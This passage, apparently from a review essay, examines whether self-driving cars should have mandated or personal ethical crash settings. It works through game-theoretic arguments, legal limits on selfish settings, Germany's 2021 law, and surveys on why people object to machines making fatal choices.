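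| Johanna's setting | Her yearly risk if all others minimise deaths | Her yearly risk if all others protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Protect the occupant | 0% | 0.2% |

As a lone self-protector, Johanna is safe in both positions: her own car spares her when she is inside it, and everyone else's spares her when she is outside. As a lone minimiser she has a 0.1% chance of dying in her own car and a 0.2% chance of dying in front of somebody else's. Her risk in either case is

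risk from her own car + 0.2% × share of other cars that protect their occupants

where the risk from her own car is 0.1% if she minimises deaths and 0 if she protects herself. Switching to self-protection therefore saves her 0.1 percentage points whatever the others do. But in the crashes where her car would have killed her, it now kills two other people. When everyone reasons as she does, they all move from a risk of 0.1% to 0.2%.

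A smaller version of the game has three people, all riding in one of two cars. *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides by Pan (2022), reproduces it from Gogoll and Müller's paper. The expected number of deaths is 1 if cars minimise harm and 1.5 if they are selfish. Those figures follow if one car holds two people, the other holds one, and either is equally likely to be the car that must choose. A selfish car then kills one or two people with equal probability.

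Gogoll and Müller add that even people who start with the generous setting will switch once they notice that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them. They conclude that only the state can prevent this, by requiring one setting in every car: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

The simulator study by Bergmann and colleagues suggests that not everyone would switch, since only a fifth of its drivers always saved themselves. If the same share of cars protected their occupants, there would be 1,200 deaths a year, much nearer to the best outcome than to the worst. But the minimisers would have a risk of 0.14% and the self-protectors 0.04%, so the generous would bear more risk to keep the selfish safe. Some people might object to that more than to the extra 200 deaths.

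### When the game stops working

This argument depends heavily on people being equally exposed to risk. A person's risk is her chance of being the occupant in such a crash if every car minimises deaths, and her chance of being outside the car if every car protects its occupant. She gains from a mandatory death-minimising setting only if she is more often outside than inside.

| Person | Chance of being the occupant | Chance of being outside | Safer rule for her |
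|---|---|---|---|
| Average resident | 0.1% | 0.2% | Minimise deaths |
| Sales rep who drives all day | 0.2% | 0.1% | Protect the occupant |
| Pensioner without a car | 0% | 0.2% | Minimise deaths |

A sales rep who drives and cares only about her own safety would be right to vote against requiring all self-driving cars to minimize total harm, because the mandate would shift risk from people who walk to people who drive. Fairness may be a good reason to shift it, since a pensioner who doesn't drive is endangered by cars that do nothing for him. But Gogoll and Müller defend the mandate by appealing to everyone's own interest, and that appeal doesn't show that the shift is fair.

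The benefit of a mandate also depends on how many people are inside and outside the car. If every crash forced a choice between one occupant and one person outside, 1,000 people would die under either rule, and a mandate would save nobody. A rule that saves the greater number would also reward people for travelling together, since a car with three people in it would be sacrificed less often.

Such crashes also have to be common enough to matter, and the game's invented figures are far too high. According to Bergmann and colleagues, about 33,000 people a year died on American roads, a risk of about 0.01% in a population of some 320 million. The game's lower risk, 0.1%, is ten times that, and it comes from dilemmas alone. If the million people had one such crash a year instead of 1,000, a mandate would save one life a year, and Johanna would reduce her risk by one in a million by protecting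 herself. Hardly anyone who thought about the odds would choose a car for that reason. Bonnefon and colleagues expect people to give these cases more weight than the odds justify because the cases are so disturbing.

The same conflict may do more harm in ordinary driving. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* points out that dilemmas with certain deaths exaggerate the choices cars normally face, such as how aggressively to move through heavy traffic or overtake a slow vehicle. *All things equal* reports that Google has described a patent for a car that positions itself in its lane to reduce its own risk. If that moves the car closer to a cyclist, it shifts a tiny risk to her. The car could do this many times a day, and a law about unavoidable crashes would not address it.

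The last assumption is that people will buy the cars whatever the rule. Take the region from the previous section, where human drivers kill 1,000 people a year and driverless cars would kill 200, five of them in dilemmas. Suppose those five are the deaths under a mandatory setting, and that self-protective cars would kill ten. With everyone in driverless cars, the mandate saves five lives. But if a share *u* of driving is driverless, the region has about

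1,000 − 800*u*

deaths a year, so each percentage point of driving that stays in human hands costs eight lives. The mandate would do more harm than good if it put off even one buyer in a hundred.

Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys led them to the same worry. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found support for this worry in Britain and Japan, where fewer people said they would buy a driverless car with any mandated setting than one with no setting specified. British respondents were divided over which rule they wanted, and most in Japan wanted cars to give priority to pedestrians. The paper concludes that a personal ethics setting might save the most lives, at least at first, because more people would buy the cars.

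This reverses Gogoll and Müller's argument, but the evidence for it is indirect. Some respondents may have lost interest because the question reminded them that the car might have to kill someone, and a dial on the dashboard would remind them too. People also ride in robotaxis without choosing the car's crash rule or knowing whether it has one. A mandate might deter private buyers but make little difference to robotaxi passengers.

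### Limits set by law

A law could allow personal settings but restrict how selfish they may be. On the continuous dial that Contissa and colleagues proposed, *x* is the weight of the passenger's life and 1 − *x* the weight of each other person's. If the car must kill either its one passenger or *n* people outside, it sacrifices the passenger whenever

*x* < (1 − *x*) × *n*, which means *n* > *x* / (1 − *x*)

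With two people outside, as in the game, it does so at any setting below two-thirds. A legal maximum of 0.6 would therefore prevent the game's bad outcome. Passengers could still choose what happens in the tunnel, where the threshold is 0.5.

Bergmann and colleagues suggest a similar compromise in which cars favor their passengers unless protecting other people would clearly save more lives. "Clearly" could mean two lives for one or five for one. The table shows what different maximum settings would require, next to the share of simulator drivers who sacrificed themselves for a group of that size.

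| Highest setting allowed (*x*) | Passenger's life counts as | Smallest group every car must save | Simulator drivers who chose to save it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 strangers | 2 people | 52% |
| 0.70 | 2.3 strangers | 3 people | 57% |
| 0.78 | 3.5 strangers | 4 people | 63% |
| 0.82 | 4.6 strangers | 5 people | about 70% |

A stricter limit saves more lives per crash, but fewer people would have made the same choice for themselves. Even under the loosest limit in the table, a car would sometimes kill a passenger who had asked to live, so that limit does not fully respect self-determination. No survey described here measured whether buyers would object less to a limit than to a single compulsory rule.

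Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving doesn't settle this. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes its treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation". The law forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics, but *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* finds that it doesn't explain what counts as a personal characteristic, or whether a car may hit a jaywalker to spare somebody who is obeying the law. The paper also calls for a clear statement on whether cars may count potential victims. A manufacturer would need all these answers before it could build a dial with legal limits.

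### A rule adopted by vote

Bracanović rejects the idea that citizens could vote for a mandatory setting, even though each would then have had a say in the rule that might kill them. He argues that a majority can be wrong, as it can be about capital punishment, and that in a society with many different values a vote cannot settle whether it is right to sacrifice some people for others.

His deeper objection is that the rule itself uses people merely as a means to save others. To show that this has nothing to do with machines, he imagines a committee of human experts who can freeze time before each crash and discuss whom to save. If they never ask the people involved, he thinks they wrong the victim just as the car would. He also compares the mandatory setting to a hospital that cuts up a healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs. Few people would accept such a hospital, partly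 because everybody would be afraid to visit it. Far more people use roads every day than happen to be suitable donors in a hospital like that.

The healthy visitor is more like a bystander on the pavement than the occupant of a car heading for two people, because the occupant is already part of the emergency. Bracanović concedes that a mandatory setting could make people less anxious by making them safer, and says he is not trying to settle what its psychological effects would be.

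His own answer is to build cars that cannot choose one life over another. He accepts that more people would die than under a mandatory setting, and supposes for the sake of argument that cars without settings would prevent 80% of road deaths and that settings would prevent the other 20%. The 20% is much too high, because someone dies in a fatal choice whichever option the car takes. Doing without settings would therefore lead to fewer extra deaths than he supposes, which helps his case. But cars without settings would still follow a common rule, such as braking in lane.

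Bracanović is right that a vote can't prove a crash rule morally correct. It might still give a legislature the authority to impose one, just as voters who oppose a speed limit still have to obey it. But such a vote might not pass. In the sixth survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants rated government regulation only 36 to 48 out of 100 on average, even when they imagined riding alone.

### Leaving the choice to manufacturers

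Governments could also let companies sell cars with different rules and let buyers choose. In a later article that Bracanović quotes, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan imagine two companies whose cars both prevent 80% of road deaths. The remaining deaths are split equally between passengers and pedestrians with the first company's cars, while nine pedestrians die for every passenger with the second's. Bonnefon and his colleagues expect buyers to flock to the second company.

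If 1,000 people died each year before, including 200 pedestrians, switching everyone to either company's cars would cut deaths to 200. With the first company's cars, 100 passengers and 100 pedestrians would die. With the second's, 20 passengers and 180 pedestrians would die, so total deaths would fall by four-fifths but only 20 pedestrians would be saved. Pedestrians can't prevent this by buying a different car, because they don't choose the cars that hit them.

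Manufacturers also have to consider people who aren't their customers. *All things equal* says Mercedes-Benz announced that it would put its occupants first, but Huang's account in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* is less straightforward. In 2016, news stories reported that a Mercedes representative had said the company's future cars would put passengers before pedestrians. He could also have meant that a car should choose saving one person for certain over a chance of saving another, which would tend to favour the passenger. Daimler, the parent company, then denied that its cars would favour anyone. Public anger may therefore stop companies from advertising a selfish rule, but it could also lead them to keep quiet about one, which would leave buyers without a real choice too.

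### Whether a law would change people's minds

People may come to accept a rule once it is law. Huang tested part of this idea in an experiment with 952 American adults, published in 2019. Participants first read one of three statements about the law. They then read about a driverless car that swerves to avoid a falling tree and heads towards two cyclists. The car's AI can either hit the cyclists, seriously injuring both, or crash into a ditch, seriously injuring the car's owner. It chooses the ditch. Participants then said whether this decision was morally prohibited, permissible or required.

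| What the law required of the car | Prohibited | Permissible | Required | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put its passengers first | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% | 311 |
| Minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 331 |
| Nothing | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% | 310 |

The share of people who thought Charlie was morally required to sacrifice its passenger rose by 14.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7, when the law was changed from putting passengers first to minimising casualties. But even when the law required Charlie to protect its passenger, almost 84% thought sacrificing him was acceptable or obligatory. Some of the 16.4% who disagreed may have been condemning Charlie for breaking the law.

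Huang suggests that this could create a feedback loop, in which a law changes what people think is right and so gains support. Two countries that started with opposite rules might then each come to see their own rule as more moral. That would complicate Bergmann and colleagues' recommendation that society adjust its rules and its moral intuitions to each other until they fit. If the law has already shaped people's intuitions, their agreement with it is weaker evidence that the law is right.

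German participants' intuitions in the simulator differed widely from German rules. Bergmann and colleagues understand Germany's ethics commission to say that cars must not be programmed to sacrifice their passengers, yet most of their participants sacrificed themselves. The commission also protects people on the pavement, who create no danger. When participants could save a group in the road by hitting one person on the pavement, 85% did so for a group of two and about 92% for larger groups. A shift as large as the one Huang found would not close this gap. The researchers want officials to explain the rules publicly, and to reconsider them if people remain unconvinced.

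His experiment also doesn't show that a law would make people more willing to buy the car. His participants judged what happened to an imaginary owner, and Bonnefon's participants approved of such sacrifices but still declined to buy. To test the effect of a law on buying, researchers would have to tell people that one had been in force for years and then ask which car they wanted. It would also be useful to test a variation Huang proposes, a law that lets owners set the priority themselves.

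A mandate would also change whom people blame. The 106 participants who thought Charlie's decision morally prohibited could name anyone they held partly responsible. Two-thirds named the company that made Charlie, 43% the lawmakers, 32% the car's owner and 11% Charlie itself. Lawmakers received blame whichever law participants had read about, including the one that required Charlie to protect the passenger.

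## Whether the reasons people give explain their objection

In Huang's experiment, some participants blamed lawmakers when a car sacrificed its owner, even though the law required the car to protect him. They may have thought lawmakers should never have allowed such cars, or they may have disapproved of the outcome first and then looked for someone to blame. Similarly, when someone gives a reason for objecting to machines making fatal choices, that reason may have caused her objection, or she may have found it afterwards to justify a reaction she already had.

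*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) describes the social intuitionist model, which holds that moral judgements come mainly from fast emotional intuitions and that deliberate reasoning often only justifies them. A reason found afterwards can still be a good one. For example, a program that knows nothing about patient A's brother may give the kidney to the wrong person, whatever first made someone dislike the program. But improving the program's judgement will win over only people whose objection actually depends on its judgement.

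Suppose a woman says she objects to a car choosing whom to hit because it can't understand the situation. If that is her reason, she should object less to a car she believes does understand. She should also object to a confused human driver for the same reason, and among other uses of machines, she should object most to those where she thinks the machine understands least. These tests can mislead, because she may have two reasons that are each enough on their own. She would then still object to a car that understood, even though her first reason was sincere.

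### Judging a crash and judging who may decide

*Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021) compared what people say about machines in general with how they judge particular crashes. The two Hiroshima University researchers recruited 529 people, mostly students in Asia and South America. Participants watched up to 15 animations in which a car changes lanes, saving one group of pedestrians and hitting another, and rated the driver's decision from one star (total disagreement) to five (total agreement). Some were told that every driver was human, and others that every driver was an AI.

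The AI's average rating was 0.10 stars higher than the human's. The 95% confidence interval is

0.103 ± 1.96 × 0.084, or about −0.06 to 0.27

so any penalty for being a machine was probably tiny. A third group rated human drivers first and then the AI in matching crashes, and gave the AI 0.10 stars less, which could also be chance.

Each participant then rated one general statement, again from 1 to 5. Some saw a neutral wording, others gave their own opinion "regardless of what society may think", and the rest judged what society would accept regardless of their own opinion.

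| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Experienced drivers may make ethical decisions (all three wordings) | 3.67 |
| Autonomous cars may make them (neutral wording) | 2.87 |
| Autonomous cars may make them (own opinion) | 3.29 |
| Autonomous cars may make them (society's opinion) | 2.85 |

Asked directly, people preferred the human. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko think this is partly because they were reporting what they believed society wanted. They treat the neutral answer as a mixture:

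neutral answer = (1 − *λ*) × own opinion + *λ* × society's opinion

The social weight, *λ*, is the drop from own opinion to the neutral answer, divided by the drop from own opinion to society's:

*λ* = 0.419 / 0.438 ≈ 0.96

On this estimate, people who rated the neutral statement were almost entirely reporting society's view. But the estimate is imprecise. It rises to 1.10 among the 333 participants the researchers considered reliable, and a weight above 1 makes no sense.

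Those 333 participants had passed a screening. In three of the crashes, the driver hit three people to save one or two of the same age group. Participants failed if they gave this three stars or more, or if they averaged under five seconds per question. Some who failed may sincerely have refused to judge by numbers. The crash ratings showed no reliable gap whether or not those who failed were included.

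The social explanation is weakened because its calculation accounts for the effect of wording only on answers about cars, while the 3.67 for human drivers pools all three wordings. If telling people to ignore society also made them 0.42 points more generous to human drivers, the human's lead would be just as large when people gave their own opinion. Even on the published figures, human drivers lead by about 0.38 points (3.67 to 3.29).

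Another, simpler explanation for the different results is that the stars measured whether participants agreed with what the driver did, while the statements measured whether they thought such drivers should be allowed to decide. Someone can agree that a car was right to hit one adult instead of three and still think it shouldn't have been allowed to choose. Laakasuo and colleagues drew the same distinction between their life-support experiments and the 2018 ratings by Bigman and Gray. So the lack of a gap doesn't show that people are insincere when they object to machines deciding, though it does count against the idea that they always think worse of a choice because a machine made it.

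### A vote, a government and trust

Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's second experiment tested whether the way a government introduces the technology affects these ratings. All 563 participants, in Bolivia, India, Japan and the United States, rated AI drivers. Beforehand, one group voted in an imaginary referendum on letting cars make ethical decisions, which always passed. Another group read that the government had already allowed this, and a control group read nothing about a policy.

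| Change in the AI's rating compared with the control group | Japan and United States | Bolivia and India |
|---|---|---|
| After voting | +0.28 stars | −0.22 stars |
| After learning of the government's decision | +0.05 stars (could be chance) | −0.15 stars |

The researchers suggest that fear of AI may partly reflect distrust of government. But they didn't ask participants how much they trusted their own government, and instead classed Japan and the United States as having good institutions and Bolivia and India as having bad ones. With only two countries in each group, wealth or familiarity with the technology could explain the difference between the groups just as well.

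People who voted against the cars and lost are more informative about self-determination. Among participants who passed the screening in Japan and the United States, these voters rated the AI's decisions 0.17 stars higher than the control group did. Having a say may make people more accepting even when they lose the vote. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the referendum but not to a side in it.

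### Why other rating experiments found a gap

*Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports the opposite result from Düsseldorf. In its first experiment, 360 participants (266 women, average age 27) judged crashes that killed either the person in the car or one, two or five pedestrians. They rated the human's action as more justifiable than the car's, whoever died, on a scale from 1 ("very reprehensible") to 6 ("very justifiable"). In a second experiment, calling the car "Alina" and describing it as if it had a mind reduced the gap but didn't remove it.

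The difference may lie in whose life was at stake. In Hiroshima's crashes, all the potential victims were pedestrians, so neither kind of driver risked anything. In Düsseldorf, a human who hit the pedestrians had the excuse of saving his own life, and one who hit the obstacle was generous because he gave his life up. A car that makes the same choices has no life to save or give up, so it gets neither the excuse nor the credit for generosity.

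The questions also differed. The word "reprehensible" invites people to judge the driver, while people can agree or disagree with a decision based on its outcome alone. The Düsseldorf question also named the driver again for each crash. Before rating the AI, participants in Hiroshima had to answer correctly whether the driver was human or an AI, but after a dozen animations of cars changing lanes, some may have stopped thinking about who was driving.

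*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed machine drivers more than human ones in simple, novel and complex situations. This fits the idea that the gap appears when people judge the driver. To test that, researchers could show the same people the same crashes, ask both questions, and vary whether the driver's own life is at risk. The samples also differ, which may matter. In the Hiroshima study, participants in Bangladesh rated the AI 0.38 stars higher than the human, while those in China rated it 0.51 lower, although the Chinese figure could be due to chance.

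### Giving the same reason about a human

A reason that people also give against a human decider can't explain why they object to machines in particular, unless they think it applies more strongly to machines. Danielson (2015) used this test in *Surprising judgments about robot drivers* (Etikk i praksis). His online survey asked whether a robot controlling a runaway train should divert it from a track with five people onto a track with one. Participants chose yes, neutral or no, then wrote a reason or voted for one that someone in their group had already written.

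The survey ran in two versions, one with 500 members of the public, including robotics experts, and one with 388 students at the University of British Columbia. About 37% of the votes were for diverting the train, 37% were neutral and 26% were against. Danielson contrasts this with a study by John Mikhail in which 90% approved of a human diverting it. Taken alone, the difference looks like a strong objection to robots killing one person to save five.

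Many participants didn't accept that anyone had to die. In one group, 30 of 118 votes went to the answer that the robot should stop the train and that managers who had prevented this should go to jail. Some people who gave this reason chose "no" and others chose "neutral", so the totals don't show how many objected to the robot's choice.

Erik Thulin, a student in Danielson's group, gave 73 paid online workers the ordinary trolley problem, with a human at the switch. Almost half (36) backed the reason that the human could also shout a warning to the person on the side track. They too hoped for an escape that the problem had ruled out, so this hope isn't specific to machines.

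Reasons that blamed the victims appeared only in the robot version. In one class, 34 of 90 votes went to the reason that the five "deserved to die for walking on the track", and similar reasons won more than 40% in two other groups. Danielson concludes that people may shift blame to bystanders when a machine decides. He calls this comparison his most tentative, because the human problem appeared in a different survey alongside questions unrelated to robots.

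His method also makes the percentages unreliable, because later participants could see how many votes each reason already had. On a follow-up question about a death that a driverless car caused by accident, all 21 students in one class thought someone was responsible, and all 20 in another thought nobody was. Across the five classes, 38 of 92 students (41%) thought someone was responsible, although Danielson writes that most found someone to blame. If each student had independently had a 41% chance of giving that answer, all 21 students in a class would have given it less than once in a hundred million times. The classes may have differed to begin with, but the students were probably also copying one another, so the sample is closer to five independent opinions than to 92.

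The test also applies to the three common objections. Participants in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to adjust another person's forecasts about as much as an algorithm's, which suggests that the wish for control isn't specific to machines. Among the 113 readers in the tunnel poll, the most common reason for hitting the child was that the child was at fault. Nobody asked them whether they would say the same of a human driver, so the poll doesn't test Danielson's finding about blame.

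### Predicting which uses people reject

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tried to predict people's objections to uses of AI from the qualities people saw in each use. Their survey, *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, is the one in which AI decisions about nuclear weapons scored 1.31 out of 7. Each of the 589 American participants was asked about 12 uses from a list of 100. They marked whether each use was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was.

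To test the prediction, the researchers left out one use, fitted a formula to the other 99 and estimated the missing rating from it. They repeated this for all 100 uses, and the estimates explained 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%, so people evidently don't just weigh harms against benefits.

For uses by organisations, the formula starts at 5.92 and adds each published weight multiplied by the share of participants who ticked the corresponding quality. The table compares using AI to rank emergency department patients with letting it decide about launching conventional bombs or missiles.

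| Quality | Ticked for patient ranking | Ticked for missiles | Weight | Effect on the missiles' predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 68% | 97% | −1.64 | −0.48 |
| Benefits someone | 39% | 11% | +1.05 | −0.29 |
| Dishonest | 11% | 34% | −2.27 | −0.52 |
| Unnatural | 38% | 64% | −2.62 | −0.68 |
| Reduces accountability | 46% | 64% | −0.99 | −0.18 |

The formula predicts 3.51 for patient ranking and 1.36 for missiles, close to the actual 3.75 and 1.34. "Unnatural" contributes most to the predicted gap of 2.15 points, and accountability contributes least.

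The reasons people give can predict their objection without explaining it. Calling a use unnatural may mean little more than that a machine shouldn't do it. A third of participants ticked "dishonest" for letting an AI launch a missile, though it is hard to see what is dishonest about that. Once people dislike something, some may tick whatever bad qualities are listed.

Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by separating people who found a use acceptable from people who didn't. The two groups broadly agreed on which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), but agreed much less on which ones benefited someone (0.20). When the researchers gave both groups equal weight, so that a use couldn't look bad merely because more people opposed it, the five qualities still explained 46.6% of the variation, a substantial share that suggests they are more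 than excuses.

The study can't show whether the three common objections cause people to oppose algorithms making these decisions, because participants couldn't select a machine's lack of understanding, self-determination or a uniform rule as a reason. It also didn't compare algorithms with human decision-makers.

### Scenarios in which everyone knows who will die

In most crash surveys, the car recognises everyone correctly and each option kills a known number of people. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the Moral Machine team itself called these assumptions technologically unrealistic. The assumptions also make it harder to find out why people object, because a participant who doesn't believe them will substitute her own estimate of the risks.

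Suppose a driver can carry on and hit two pedestrians or swerve and kill the one person in the car. A participant wants as few deaths as possible. She thinks that a human who reports seeing two pedestrians is right 90% of the time, but that a car is right only 40% of the time and otherwise has mistaken shadows for people. The expected deaths from carrying on are

human driver: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

car: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

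Suppose a respondent doubts that a self-driving car can reliably detect people ahead. Swerving would kill one person whoever is driving, but she is less sure that it would save anyone when the car makes the decision. She therefore wants a human driver to swerve and the car to carry on. A researcher who assumed she believed the scenario's description would conclude that she applies different moral principles to machines, even though she applies the same principle to both. People readily reject what a scenario tells them, as Danielson's participants did when they insisted that the train could stop.

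Such scenarios may also give people the wrong idea of what self-driving cars do. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* argues that debates about trolley problems lead the public to expect dilemmas to be the cars' main difficulty. Its survey of 406 people tested the narrower question of how descriptions of the cars affect people's willingness to use them. After judging eight dilemmas, participants read six descriptions of self-driving cars and rated how likely they would be to use each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.56 for neutral descriptions, 0.43 for ones that stressed crashes, and 0.69 for ones that described benefits and compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers.

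This is evidence that willingness to use the cars depends on what people have just read. But the order never changed, so some of the rise at the end may come from accumulating information. Because everyone judged the dilemmas first, the survey also can't show whether the dilemmas themselves distort expectations. Testing that would require a second group who read the descriptions without judging the dilemmas first.

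The same survey found that giving people only 15 seconds to answer made them slightly more likely to choose swerving. Whether they imagined themselves as the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer made no reliable difference, though it did in the experiments by Mayer and colleagues.

Virtual reality can change answers much more. In one experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 70% of participants pushed the man off the footbridge in a simulation, but only 20% endorsed doing so in a questionnaire. In another, with 107 participants, those in the simulation gave more reasons about others, while those who read the dilemma gave more about themselves. If people's reasons change with how a dilemma is presented, they are poor evidence of a settled conviction. However, Sütfeld and colleagues found that simulation made little difference to choices in driving dilemmas.

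### Whose reasons, and who sorts them

Self-selection biases some findings more than others. The students in the Hiroshima study don't represent their countries, but they were randomly assigned to rate human or AI drivers, so the two groups should be similar and the comparison is sound for people like them. Random assignment can't correct a count of reasons in the same way. If a robotics website attracts people who value personal freedom, "freedom" will be a leading reason however carefully the researchers count.

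The count also depends on how people sort the answers. "A computer doesn't know what I would want" could mean that the machine lacks understanding or that the speaker should decide. Suppose two readers sort 100 answers into these two categories, each putting 70 in the first and 30 in the second, and agree on 80 answers. If they had sorted at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on

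0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of reliability, compares their actual agreement with that figure:

*κ* = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. So 80% agreement, which sounds high, is only about halfway from chance to perfect. Danielson avoided some of this sorting by letting participants vote, but he still had to decide which reasons counted as blaming the victims, and voting let participants influence each other.

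Very few of the people in these studies have experience with the systems they are judging. Eriksson and colleagues measured experience of each use on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.34 for cars with nobody on board, 1.50 for ranking emergency patients and 1.07 for launching conventional weapons. People with more experience of AI in general were more accepting of its uses, but the correlation was only 0.22, or about 5% of the variation between people.

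People who already like AI may use it more, but that can't easily explain why experience was also associated with acceptance for uses by organisations, which people often don't choose. Still, a passenger who has taken a hundred uneventful robotaxi rides won't have learned from them how the car would choose between her and a child.

*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement (2026)* points out that surveys also tend to ask people how risky they find self-driving cars without asking how risky they find human drivers. It cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. They have more to fear from a human driver's mistakes, so they may have been comparing the cars with human drivers even though the questions didn't ask them to.
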